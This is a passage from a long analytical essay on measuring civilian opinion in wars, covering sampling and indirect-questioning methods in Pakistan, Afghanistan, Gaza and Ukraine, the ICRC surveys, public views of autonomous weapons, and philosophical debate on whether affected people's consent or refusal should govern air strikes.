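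The correction can be large. Imagine a sample of 60 elders, who each know 40 other displaced people, and 40 labourers, who each know 10. If 80 per cent of the elders and 40 per cent of the labourers approve of drones, unweighted approval is 64 per cent. An elder was four times as likely as a labourer to receive a coupon, so each elder should count for a quarter as much. This weighting reduces the elders' share of the sample from 60 to 27 per cent, and approval to 51 per cent.

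This works only if acquaintance is mutual and chains of acquaintances connect the whole group. Respondents must know roughly how many contacts they have and pass coupons to them more or less at random. Recruitment chains must also be long enough that the choice of first respondents no longer affects the results. War makes most of these conditions harder to meet. If supporters of the strikes gave coupons only to people they trusted to agree with them, weighting by number of contacts would not correct the bias. A family that neighbours shunned after a strike might receive no coupons.

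Even when its assumptions hold, respondent-driven sampling usually gives less precise results than a simple random sample of the same size, because friends resemble each other. The coupon records also show who knows whom, and in Waziristan both the militants and the state would have wanted that information. The method could still have made Shah's 79 per cent much easier to interpret, but it would have required a safe place to keep the records.

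### Persuading people to answer

Interviewers can reduce non-response by getting local leaders to vouch for them and by returning to people who did not take part the first time. Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) did both in Afghanistan for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*. Their survey company hired local interviewers and asked elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders for permission to enter villages. The sample covered 21 districts in five mostly Pashtun provinces, and NATO's force in Afghanistan (ISAF) considered nine of them to be under Taliban control. Even so, only four of the 204 chosen villages were inaccessible.

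Nearly 70 per cent of the men agreed to take part at the first contact, and the final rate was 89 per cent, or 2,754 interviews from 3,097 attempts. The researchers recorded why the other 343 attempts failed. In 138 cases interviewers found no adult man to interview, and 62 people said they were too busy. These records make it easier to judge how much the missing interviews could affect the result. If everyone missed had given the same answer, the result could have moved by at most 11 points, whereas the people who did not answer in the 2010 tribal areas poll leave a range of 25 points.

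Getting this access meant that the Taliban knew the interviewers were coming. On average, three other people were present at each interview. A villager might have taken part because refusing seemed riskier, so the high participation rate doesn't show that people felt free to speak. The researchers also achieved the 89 per cent rate partly by leaving women out altogether, which introduced a large coverage error.

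The interviewers took risks too. The Taliban pulled one from a car and blackened his face with motor oil because he was clean-shaven. A district manager put the last completed questionnaires on a fruit truck to Kabul and was wounded by a roadside bomb the next day. The researchers note that interviewers in such conditions may prefer to make up answers at home, so supervisors watched or rechecked a quarter of the interviews.

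### List experiments

If respondents are afraid of being overheard, the simplest remedy is to interview them alone. Where this is impossible, researchers can use indirect questioning, which estimates a group's views without revealing any one person's answer.

In a list experiment, researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. Interviewers read the first group, say, three proposals for FATA and ask how many they support, without asking which. The second group hears the same three proposals plus American drone strikes. If the first group supports 1.62 items on average and the second supports 1.91, the difference of 0.29 should come from the added item, so about 29 per cent of people support the strikes. Nobody listening can tell whether a man who answers "two" supports the strikes.

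This works only if people count honestly and if adding the drones does not change how they judge the other proposals. The estimate is also much less precise than one from a direct question, because it includes the variation in people's answers to the three ordinary proposals. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group of 500 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.81/500 + 0.81/500), or about 0.11, so support could easily be anywhere from 18 to 40 per cent.

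A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The list experiment would need almost 14,000 respondents to match that, so it is worth using when researchers suspect a lot of lying. If 38 per cent of the people who said they were opposed in the 2010 poll had been hiding their support, true support would have been 50 per cent instead of 21.5. A list experiment of the same size as the poll should have revealed that gap, but it could not have reliably detected a gap of 5 points.

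The choice of ordinary items also matters. At least 96 per cent of the 2010 respondents considered new schools, better health care and a stronger economy important goals. If these were the only ordinary items on a list, nearly everyone would support all three, and a person who also supported drone strikes would have to reveal it by answering "four". Researchers can reduce this problem, called a ceiling effect, by including competing proposals, so that few people support all of them.

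*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) describes a list experiment that failed in Afghanistan, using the same 2,754 men. One third of the men heard a list of three items and said how many they broadly supported: President Hamid Karzai's government, a national development programme and local farmers. Another third heard the same list with foreign forces added, and the last third heard it with the Taliban added.

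In the first group, 188 of 918 men said they supported none of the items and 200 said they supported all three. In the second group, whose list also included the Taliban, not one of 918 men answered "none" or "four". Sincere answers could produce this pattern only if everyone who supported none of the ordinary items supported the Taliban and nobody who supported all three did, which is very unlikely. The men more likely avoided both answers because "none" would have shown that they did not support the Taliban and "four" that they did. Subtracting the first group's average from the second's gives 22 per cent support for the Taliban, but this estimate is unreliable when so many men were avoiding certain answers.

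The list with foreign forces worked better, and 24 men did answer "four". The responses implied that about 5 per cent supported the foreign forces, with a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points even before allowing for clustering. The method therefore produced a misleading result for the group that people feared most and a very imprecise one for the foreign forces.

### Endorsement experiments

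Endorsement experiments conceal the sensitive subject further. Researchers ask one group how much it supports a policy, and ask another group the same question but mention that a particular organisation supports the policy. If the second group's support is lower, people probably dislike the organisation, though nobody has had to say so.

*Poverty and Support for Militant Politics* (Blair, Fair and colleagues, 2013) used this method with 6,000 people in Pakistan. Respondents rated plans to vaccinate against polio, teach maths and science in religious schools, reform the Frontier Crimes Regulations and redefine the Afghan border. Half of them heard that militant groups supported these plans, with four groups randomly matched to the four plans.

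People were much readier to answer endorsement questions than direct ones. When interviewers asked directly about al-Qaeda, 22 per cent gave no answer, but no endorsement question went unanswered by more than 7.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the answers were honest, but argue that any other explanation would take "a fairly contorted story". They may be too confident, because a respondent could easily guess why an interviewer had mentioned the Taliban and rate the policy lower to appear respectable.

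Hearing that the Afghan Taliban supported a policy lowered the policy's average rating by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Naming the other militant groups lowered it by about a point. Researchers can use such results to compare groups of people, and they found that poor Pakistanis disliked the militants more than middle-class Pakistanis did. But they can't convert a fall of 1.5 points into the percentage of people who oppose the Taliban, which is what readers of a poll usually want to know.

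Endorsement experiments also need policies that people have heard of but don't feel so strongly about that an endorsement makes no difference. In Afghanistan, Lyall and colleagues used only policies that both the Taliban and ISAF had actually endorsed, such as prison reform and elected district councils. The Pakistan experiment paired groups with policies at random, so some respondents heard that the Afghan Taliban favoured vaccination and others heard that al-Qaeda did. Respondents who doubted this might have stopped trusting the interviewer.

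Neither study measured opinion in FATA. The Pakistani sample covered the country's four provinces but not the tribal areas, and the other study was in Afghanistan. An endorsement experiment measures attitudes to whoever endorses a policy, so in FATA it could have shown whether people disliked the American military, but not whether they would accept a particular strike. Researchers could have used a list experiment to ask about the strikes themselves. With either method, interviewers would not have known who supported the strikes, so they could not have asked those people why.

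### The dispute over polls in Gaza

In August 2024 the Israeli army released what it said were captured Hamas documents showing that Hamas had secretly falsified PCPSR's results. The published poll from March 2024 had found that 71 per cent of Palestinians supported Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but the army claimed the real figure was 30.7 per cent, the Times of Israel reported. The army did not accuse the pollsters of taking part, according to Ynetnews' *Hamas fudges opinion polls to hide diminishing support, IDF says*.

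Khalil Shikaki, who directs the institute, called falsification "highly unlikely" and promised to investigate. He told Jewish Insider (2024) that the Gaza interviewers had worked with the institute for more than 20 years, and that the institute received each interview as soon as it was finished. He also described the release of the documents as part of a political struggle between the army and Israel's prime minister. The fact-checker Abo Marq (2024), in *Misbar Finds Discrepancies in IOF's Claims of Hamas Falsifying PSR Opinion Poll*, reported inconsistencies in the documents themselves.

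A few dishonest interviewers could not have carried out the alleged fraud. To raise support for the attack from 30.7 per cent to 71 per cent, somebody would have had to change 58 per cent of the answers that did not support it. Hamas would have needed control of most of the interviewers or access to the data, and it would have had to keep the false answers consistent with each person's other answers.

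Sending interviews straight to a server makes it much harder to alter the data afterwards. PSR's claim that nobody can intercept or manipulate the data is too strong, because an interviewer under pressure can enter a false answer before sending it, and a frightened respondent can give one. Shikaki acknowledged to Ynetnews that he could not know whether Hamas had provided false information.

In October 2025, PCPSR found that 44 per cent of Gazans would accept the disarmament of Hamas if it kept the war from resuming, compared with 18 per cent in the West Bank. Hamas is unlikely to have invented that result, and fear of Hamas would probably have lowered the figure. This offers some reassurance, but it does not show that the March 2024 poll was reliable, because conditions in Gaza were different then.

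An independent team could test that poll by checking the times and places of the interviews, if the tablets recorded them, and by contacting some respondents again. PCPSR could also add a list experiment to future polls. With 440 respondents in Gaza, its margin of error would be about 17 points, or somewhat more after allowing for clustering. That is far too wide to track ordinary changes in opinion but narrow enough to detect a 40-point falsification, provided respondents did not avoid the revealing answers, as the men in Afghanistan had.

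## What do civilians in other wars say about the force used around them?

Most studies of Pakistan's tribal areas asked whether residents approved of drone strikes. Researchers in Afghanistan and Ukraine have asked what makes one use of force more acceptable to civilians than another, which comes closer to measuring their values.

### Afghans harmed by coalition attacks

The law of war has three main rules about harming civilians. Distinction forbids attacking them on purpose. Necessity forbids accidental harm that the attackers could have avoided while still achieving their military aim. Proportionality forbids accidental harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage of that particular attack. As a moral principle, proportionality instead weighs the harm against the aim of the whole war, which must be just.

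Janina Dill's *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data* (2019) describes a study of whether civilians apply these rules to their own injuries and losses. The 87 interviewees had fled southern Afghanistan for two camps in Kabul, where the interviews took place in 2015. All had suffered injuries or lost relatives in attacks they attributed to the American-led coalition and its Afghan allies. Camp elders helped find them but were less willing to approach women, who made up only 18 of the 87. The interviewees first told their stories without interruption, then said whether they thought the harm was deliberate, whether more care could have prevented it, and whom they blamed.

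Seventy civilians thought the coalition had harmed them by accident, 14 thought it had done so on purpose, and three were unsure. Of the 70, 24 put all the blame on the Taliban or another armed group, and only two blamed the coalition alone. Of the 14, six blamed the coalition alone and none fully absolved it. People also blamed the coalition more often when they thought the harm was avoidable. Fifty-one of the 70 thought a more careful attack would have spared them, and 27 per cent of these did not blame the coalition, compared with 59 per cent of the 17 who thought the harm unavoidable.

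These answers fit the legal rules of distinction and necessity, but the interviewees did not reason in terms of proportionality. Most had never considered the attack's military importance, and Dill dropped the question after 45 interviews because it often confused people and sometimes upset them. The interviewees cared more about the war's overall aim. Of the 77 who answered a general question about this, 69 accepted that an army with a legitimate aim could kill civilians as a side effect, but nobody thought the coalition's aim was fully legitimate. A commander could therefore convince a lawyer of a strike's military value without giving the victims any reason they would recognise.

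The study cannot show how many Afghans blamed the coalition, and Dill did not intend it to. All the participants had ended up in the capital of a government the coalition supported, and people who fled elsewhere may have been less forgiving. The answers also do not show that beliefs about an attack caused the blame. Someone who already hated the Americans might have been more likely to call an accident deliberate, especially after an air strike, when nobody on the ground can tell what the crew intended.

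Many of those who thought the harm was avoidable pointed to American technology. One had heard that the Americans could tell black chickens from white ones from the air, and asked why they could not recognise women and children. Civilians may likewise be less willing to believe in accidents when an army advertises its targeting software as precise.

### What Ukrainians would give up, and for what

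*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 about how their country should defend itself. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Both used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. In the repeat, each person saw four pairs of strategies that President Zelensky might follow and chose one from each pair on a tablet. The survey randomly set each feature of a strategy to one of three levels.

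| Feature | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No concessions | Recognise Crimea as Russian | Recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian |
| Political outcome | Full autonomy | Neutrality, without EU or NATO membership | A Russian-controlled government in Kyiv |
| Civilians killed in three months | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Soldiers killed in three months | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
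| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Half of the respondents in the repeat saw a harsher version that covered a year, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed and a nuclear risk of up to 45 per cent.

Because the features are assigned at random, strategies that end in a Russian-controlled government involve, on average, the same deaths and territory as strategies that preserve full autonomy. If people choose one kind less often, the political outcome must be the reason. Suppose they choose 64 per cent of the strategies with full autonomy and 33 per cent of those with a Russian-controlled government. The effect of Russian control, which statisticians call an average marginal component effect, is then 33 − 64, or −31 percentage points. The researchers found an effect of about this size in the repeat, compared with −36 points in 2022. Conceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk reduced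 the chance that people would choose a strategy by 20 points in 2022, but by only 12 points in the repeat.

If people were weighing lives against outcomes, deaths should have counted more heavily against strategies with worse outcomes, but the researchers found no significant difference. When both strategies in a pair had the same territorial and political outcome, respondents clearly preferred fewer deaths and less nuclear risk. When the outcomes differed, neither deaths nor nuclear risk changed the chance of choosing a strategy by as much as 6 percentage points. Most people seem to have decided on the outcome first and considered the deaths only when the outcomes were the same.

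"At any cost" is still too strong a description of everyone. When only one strategy in a pair led to a Russian-controlled government, respondents rejected it in about 77 per cent of choices in the repeat, compared with 79 per cent in 2022. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford describes the 2022 figure as the share of people who opposed every such option, but it appears to be an average over choices. One person could therefore have rejected Russian control in one pair and accepted it in another.

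The harsher version produced almost the same results, which Dill and colleagues take as evidence that far more deaths would not have changed people's minds. But both versions also described the three levels of deaths as about half, equal to or twice an earlier toll, so respondents who went by those words rather than the numbers were answering much the same question in both.

People more affected by the war were more willing to accept concessions, though they were no more sensitive to deaths. Ethnic Russians also objected less to concessions. The national average therefore overstates how firmly the people closest to the fighting rejected a compromise. This may not hold in other wars, since Dill and colleagues cite studies in which exposure to violence hardened people's attitudes.

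### How quickly the answers went out of date

Gallup has repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether their country should fight until it wins or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. In 2022, 73 per cent wanted to fight on and 22 per cent wanted to negotiate. Support for negotiation rose to 52 per cent in 2024, and Gallup's *Ukrainian Support for War Effort Collapses* put it at 69 per cent in July 2025. According to Gallup (2026), opinion has since stabilised, with 66 per cent for negotiation and 24 per cent for fighting until victory.

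Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War* (2025) pointed out that supporting negotiation does not mean accepting Russia's terms. Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026) reports a telephone poll that the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology finished on 2 December 2026. When asked about handing the rest of Donbas to Russia in exchange for Western security guarantees, 61 per cent of respondents called it absolutely unacceptable and 33 per cent said they would agree. UNN (2026) reported that the figures in April were 57 and 36 per cent. If the Gallup and Kyiv polls describe the same public, at least 27 per cent of Ukrainians both want negotiations as soon as possible and reject this concession.

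The Kyiv institute gave other respondents more detailed versions of the deal. When Ukraine had to withdraw first and the American guarantees were limited, 75 per cent rejected it. When Western troops would arrive first, with a duty to repel any new Russian attack, 51 per cent rejected it. Only about 340 people heard each version, so chance could almost explain the difference between 51 and 61 per cent, but not the difference between 51 and 75 per cent. Many people were evidently judging both what the land was worth to them and whether the guarantees would work.

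Some answers changed within weeks. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, reported that the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war for as long as it takes had risen to 62 per cent in October, as Washington eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine. By the start of December it had fallen to 55 per cent. Grushetskyi attributes this mainly to growing uncertainty, because the share who could not answer had risen to 18 per cent.

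An AI system that had stored Gallup's 2022 result would now be wrong about what most Ukrainians want their government to do, though one that had stored their rejection of Russian rule would still have been roughly right at the start of 2025. Opinions about how to pursue a goal seem to change sooner than opinions about the goal itself, but not at a steady rate. Support for fighting on fell by 10 points in the first year, by 39 over the next two, and then not at all. At a minimum, the system would have to store the date, the question's wording and the terms on offer with every answer, and someone would have to keep repeating the polls. Ukrainians also appear to want a fresh say. In a poll by the Rating group in November 2026, 72 per cent wanted a referendum to decide on territorial concessions, according to UNN's *72% украинцев считают, что территориальные уступки должен решать народ на референдуме*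 (2026).

### The Red Cross surveys

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has commissioned surveys about the rules of war since 1999. Its *People on War* (2016) covers 17,762 people in 16 countries. Ten of the countries were affected by armed conflict, and the other six were Switzerland and the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most national samples had 800 to 1,000 people, but the American one had 5,000. Respondents said whether various ways of weakening an enemy were "wrong or just part of war".

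| Action | "Wrong" in conflict-affected countries | "Wrong" in the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking fighters in populated places, knowing that many civilians would die | 78% | 50% |
| Depriving civilians of food, medicine or water | 84% | 66% |
| Attacking hospitals, ambulances and health workers | 89% | 79% |

The results for individual countries do not fit well with the idea that living through war makes people more protective of civilians. On attacks in populated places, Israel, which counts as conflict-affected, had the lowest figure of all, 23 per cent. The United States had 36 per cent, Palestine 56 per cent and China 75 per cent. The published averages also appear to give populous countries more weight. If every country counts equally, the averages become 69 and 58 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 28 points to 11.

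Some of the samples are weak too. Interviewers found Syrians in Lebanon by snowball sampling, and in South Sudan they reached only the capital. In Yemen, 100 per cent of 802 people interviewed by telephone called all three actions wrong, which is hard to believe during a civil war. The wording is also a problem, because a person can think an attack is both wrong and part of war.

*Millennials on War* (2019), a later Ipsos survey for the ICRC, found the opposite pattern among 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in seven countries in conflict and nine at peace. Asked whether fighters should avoid civilian casualties as much as possible even if this made their military aims harder to achieve, 73 per cent agreed in the countries in conflict and 83 per cent in those at peace. On a similar question in 2016 that did not mention the military cost, support was higher in the conflict-affected countries, by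 87 to 81 per cent. The countries and age groups also changed between the surveys, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered.

Neither survey isolates the people affected by war. In 2019, only 46 per cent of respondents in the countries in conflict said they had experienced war directly. The share ranged from 31 per cent in Ukraine to 96 per cent in Syria. A national sample mixes affected people with others who, like the resident of Lahore, mostly follow the war from a distance.

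### What depends on who is fighting

People almost everywhere want civilians spared. In 2019, majorities in all 16 countries surveyed put avoiding civilian casualties ahead of military convenience. The lowest figure was 59 per cent, in Palestine. Resistance to foreign power is also common. Far more people in FATA wanted the Pakistani military to pursue militants than wanted the Americans to do so alone, and Ukrainians objected more to a Russian-controlled government than to any loss of territory.

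How many deaths people will accept varies much more with who is fighting and why. The Ukrainians were considering losses in their own country's defence, while the Afghans were considering deaths caused by a foreign army whose aims they doubted. Most of the Afghans would still have accepted some civilian deaths in a war that brought peace. The two groups may have had similar values, but a system that learned from Ukrainians how much loss people tolerate would have been badly wrong in Helmand.

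Americans weighed Afghan deaths differently again. In an experiment described by OpenGlobalRights, their support for a large strike fell by more than 20 per cent when the target was less important, so they considered military value, which most of the Afghan victims had never thought about. But 44 per cent still preferred the larger strike, which would kill 180 more Afghan civilians, even when military leaders said it would have little effect on the war.

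### Autonomous weapons and AI

No survey or interview study since 2025 appears to have asked people living in a war what they think of AI targeting or autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2019, Ipsos asked a related question about how replacing human fighters with fully autonomous robots and drones would affect civilian casualties. Of all respondents, 36 per cent expected more casualties, 32 per cent fewer and 24 per cent no difference. The published results do not separate the countries in conflict from the rest.

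Much more is known about the views of people far from the fighting. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. They acknowledge that they left out places in active conflict, such as Ukraine. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, they found the last of these least acceptable. The best predictor of support for military AI overall was whether a person thought AI in general was good for society.

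Jungherr and colleagues had expected this because most people have little direct experience of military technology and so judge it by what they think of AI in ordinary life. Someone who has lived under drones for years has that experience, so these results are a poor guide to what they would say.

Earlier poll results also differ on how much human control matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2015 survey in which 71 per cent wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones. In a 2024 Japanese survey, respondents had no significant preference between the two but wanted to protect civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, where information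 about targeting risks affected support but the identity of the enemy did not. Few of these respondents had reason to fear that a machine would mistake them for a target.

Ukraine would be the easiest place to start filling this gap, because the Kyiv institute already adds its own questions about the war to a regular telephone survey and randomly varies their wording. It could describe the same strike to all respondents, tell half that an officer had picked the target and half that software had, and compare their answers.

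## Should the approval or refusal of affected people decide anything?

Suppose a survey had none of the faults of the FATA surveys, so interviewers could reach everyone, nobody was afraid to answer, and the question was clear. A commander would still have to work out which actions the results permitted.

The views of affected people could play four roles. They could count as consent, which makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, as a patient's consent does for surgery. They could work as a veto, so that nobody may act if the people affected refuse. They could be evidence about people's interests, since residents know things about the place where they live that a pilot does not. Or they could support a claim to be heard, so that whoever decides owes the residents a hearing and an explanation, even if the decision goes against them.

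A poll answer can hardly be consent, because people consent to a particular party doing a particular thing. People who told interviewers in 2010 that they supported American drone strikes were describing their attitude to a campaign. They were not giving the CIA permission to risk their lives, and nobody had asked them for it. Their answers can still be evidence, but it is easy to mistake them for permission.

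### The argument from consent

Philosophers have mostly discussed consent to force in connection with humanitarian intervention, in which a foreign army protects people from their own rulers or neighbours. They usually start with a single victim. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes a man in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man in the lift is committed to non-violence and tells her not to. Many people think it would then be wrong to shoot. Parry explains why, and extends the explanation to groups, in roughly these steps:

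1. Killing anyone requires a positive reason. Attackers may lose their right not to be killed, but this only removes an objection to killing them.
2. When a stranger kills an attacker to defend someone, most of the reason is the good it does the victim.
3. Competent people control whether others may use their good as a reason, much as they control the use of their bodies and property.
4. So if a lone victim refuses, the stranger no longer has enough reason to kill.
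5. In a group, each refusal removes only that person's good from the reasons for a rescue.
6. If the rescue would also harm innocent people, the good of those who have not refused must be large enough to outweigh that harm.

Parry defends step 2 against the objection that the passer-by should shoot to prevent an injustice, whatever the victim wants. In Parry's example, two rocks are falling from a cliff. The wind dislodged one, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A murderer pushed the other, which will kill one person. A walker who can destroy only one rock should surely destroy the one dislodged by the wind. If preventing an injustice matters less than preventing a broken leg, it is unlikely to justify a killing by itself.

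Step 3 is more controversial. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that a person's survival is valuable to everyone, and that the person cannot cancel this value by refusing help. Parry replies that a doctor may not force a blood transfusion on a patient who refuses it for religious reasons, even though that patient's life is just as valuable. This seems right, and it is hard to accept the patient's refusal while ignoring the refusal of the man in the lift.

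McMahan (2009), in *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality*, defends a much smaller role for consent. In passages that Parry quotes, McMahan accepts that a single victim can refuse rescue but doubts that this matters much for groups. If five people are in the lift, and four refuse rescue while one wants to live, shooting the attacker seems right, and it would still seem right if forty refused. McMahan concludes that the usual conditions for a just war, especially proportionality, already serve the purpose that consent is supposed to serve. Widespread refusal would still suggest that an intervention might fail.

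Parry replies with a version of the case in which the passer-by has a grenade instead of a rifle, so saving the five would also kill a bystander. An illustrative rule might be that killing one innocent person as a side effect is justified only if it saves at least five. Under this rule, the rescue is permissible if all five accept it. If four refuse, the grenade would kill one person for the sake of only one other, which is wrong. Since wars nearly always kill bystanders, refusal can matter in most of them.

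On these numbers, even one refusal would leave the other four without rescue. Parry still thinks the lone pacifist has no duty to accept rescue, because nobody has a reason to create a justification for killing an innocent person. If a runaway trolley is heading for four people, a man standing safely beside the track has no reason to step in front of it just to put a fifth life at stake and make it permissible to divert the trolley towards a bystander.

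This is convincing about the man beside the track, who would be putting an extra life in danger, but less so about the pacifist in the lift, who is already in danger. The grenade would save five people whether or not the pacifist lets anyone count the fifth. Anyone who thinks the fifth life should count regardless will be closer to McMahan's view.

### Eighty villagers for, twenty against

Suppose militants hold a village of 100 people. Eighty villagers want an air strike on the militants and twenty refuse. Without a strike, each villager has a 10 per cent chance of being killed by the militants in the coming year. A strike would end that danger, but each villager would have a 2 per cent chance of being killed by it. Everyone would be safer, including the twenty who refuse, and expected deaths would fall from ten to two.

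The eighty who approve cannot consent for the twenty who do not, because a person who consents gives up only their own claim against a harm. A patient who signs a consent form does not permit the surgeon to operate on a neighbour. Majorities bind minorities on matters such as taxes through institutions with authority over those matters, but the village has no institution with authority to decide whose life a missile may put at risk.

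It is doubtful that a majority can consent on behalf of everyone affected. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman deny that a group has "normative dominion over its members" when basic rights are at stake. They argued that a majority of victims cannot refuse rescue for the rest, using the example of an army that could free a group of slaves, most of whom did not want it to intervene. Their reasoning also counts against letting a majority accept missiles on behalf of the rest.

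The eighty could reply that inaction carries a greater risk. It does, but a crew that fires kills the people its missile hits, whereas a crew that stays at its base fails to save the villagers whom the militants kill. Most people think killing needs a much stronger justification than failing to save.

Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, describes a woman whom an attacker is 99 per cent likely to paralyse from the waist down. A rescuer could shoot the attacker, but she would have a 5 per cent chance of losing the use of an arm. The odds favour shooting, but Bowen thinks shooting would be wrong if she refused. The twenty villagers are in much the same position, and their neighbours' disagreement does not take away their rights.

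McMahan has also argued that people who stand to gain from an intervention may have to bear some of its risks, since they would be worse off without it. Bowen answers that people who refused the intervention have grounds for complaint, because they said they would rather it did not go ahead. Eggert (2018) goes further and argues that standing to benefit is morally irrelevant when the benefit is protection from a wrongful harm. On that view, bombing a villager is no easier to justify because militants are also threatening the village.

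The danger of inaction still matters, because the eighty have a claim to be rescued. On an approach like Bowen's or Parry's, the benefit to them has to outweigh the risk to the twenty. The strike would reduce expected deaths among the eighty from 8 to 1.6, a gain of 6.4. The benefit to the twenty does not count, since they refused it, but their 2 per cent risk, or 0.4 expected deaths, counts in full. The ratio of benefit to risk is 16 to 1, well above Parry's illustrative threshold of 5 to 1, so the strike would be permissible.

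If the strike had a 5 per cent chance of killing each villager, it would prevent 4 expected deaths among the eighty and cause 1 among the twenty. It would be wrong, even though it would still halve the expected number of deaths. Justifying it would take 84 supporters, compared with 56 when the risk was 2 per cent. Nobody knows the correct threshold, and some philosophers would not add up small risks in this way. But the example shows why no fixed percentage of support could be enough for every strike.

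Bowen also gives an 80 to 20 example, in which the supporters live in cities and most of those who refuse live in the mountains. Pilots may fly high over the cities to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although this makes their bombs less accurate. Over the mountains, they must take as much care as they would over a neutral country. In the village, the two groups live side by side, so a crew could not treat them differently, but it could use a smaller weapon or wait until the militants were on the road.

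Applying Bowen's rule through surveys would be dangerous, because a district that expressed approval would be inviting more risk. Bowen recognises that some people would refuse in order to be safer, and thinks their refusals should probably count anyway. But pollsters could no longer treat a refusal as evidence of what people thought of the intervention.

The campaign in FATA differed from a humanitarian intervention because the United States justified it mainly as a defence of Americans. Many residents were therefore bystanders to someone else's defence. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, holds that a bystander who willingly accepts a risk makes a defensive attack easier to justify, because that risk then counts for less. A resident of Miranshah who supported the strikes could have accepted the risk to themselves, but not the risk to the family next door.

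A veto is more plausible for aid than for rescue by force. Parry cites Scott Wisor, who argues that opposition from the intended beneficiaries is a "near-decisive reason" to reject an aid project. If software recommended that an agency move a village before a predicted attack and the families refused to go, the agency could offer transport again but should not force them to leave. The case is harder when one family's refusal would block the only road out for the others.

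### Majority opinion and the agency of residents

The village example also bears on Tahir and Ahmad's dispute with Shah. Tahir and Ahmad object to settling questions of life and death by majority opinion. Shah replied that this objection denied residents their agency "in deciding what's good for them".

Tahir and Ahmad are right that even if most respondents endorsed the strikes, they could not accept the risk for those who did not. A man who would accept the risk of a missile to be rid of the Taliban is deciding what is good for himself. Shah uses the phrase "good for them" as if a whole population were one such person.

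However, Shah is right that residents' opinions matter. Many of them had lived through both drone strikes and artillery fire, so their comparison of the two was better evidence about the damage than an outsider's guess. If planners had ignored it, they would have left the judgement to people who knew less about the damage and faced less danger from it.

If a majority cannot authorise the strikes, the large majority who opposed them in the 2010 poll could not forbid them just by being a majority. But this weakens the opponents' case less than the supporters'. Supporters had no right to put others at risk comparable to each opponent's individual right not to be put at risk, which each would have had even if only 30 per cent had refused.

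Affected people have a claim to be heard however few they are, and that claim continues after a strike. The protesters at Hurmuz in 2025 wanted to know who had killed four children. A government could owe them an answer even if the strike had been lawful and most of the district had approved of it. Urgency can excuse a commander from consulting people beforehand, but it does not excuse the years of official silence that followed many American strikes.

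### Whose answers count?

The choice of whom to ask can determine the result. Parry imagines a vote on capping footballers' pay in Britain. Fans of the richest clubs would reject the cap, fans of all the clubs together would approve it, and the whole British public would reject it. Another vote could not settle which of these groups should decide, because someone would first have to choose who votes in it.

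A common answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Warren (2017) explains its appeal by noting that people without such influence are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control, a description that fits life under drones quite well.

The all-affected principle is hard to limit to anything short of everyone. Who is affected depends on which option is chosen, and that depends on who takes part in the decision. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. Angell and Huseby (2020) note that a complete version of the principle must specify whether it covers actual, probable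 or merely possible effects. For an air strike, probable effects seem the most sensible choice, because nobody knows the actual effects in advance and a missile could hit anyone within range.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those subject to the laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in its best version, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle would have given the people of FATA a strong claim against Pakistan, which governed them under the Frontier Crimes Regulations. But the United States made no laws for them, so the principle would have given them no say over its missile strikes.

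Another possibility is to ask all the citizens of the country where the force is used. Parry objects that if France were considering intervening to stop sectarian killings in Northern Ireland, the English could outvote everyone who lived there. Pakistan's national polls have a similar fault, since a resident of Lahore counts as much as a resident of Mir Ali. Asking the people whom the force would probably affect is better, but the effects differ so much from person to person that giving everyone an equal say would also be unfair.

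**Displaced people** are still affected by strikes on the area they left, which may destroy their houses or help determine whether they can return. The displaced Mehsuds whom the 2010 poll missed should have had a say in the future of South Waziristan, though people still living there had more at stake in the next day's strikes.

Relatives abroad are easier to reach than people in the conflict zone and often freer to speak, but they do not bear the same risks. Parry also points out that political disagreement is one reason people emigrate, so Cubans and Iranians in the United States often differ politically from those who stayed. Relatives abroad may know their home towns well and grieve for people there, but they cannot accept a risk on those people's behalf.

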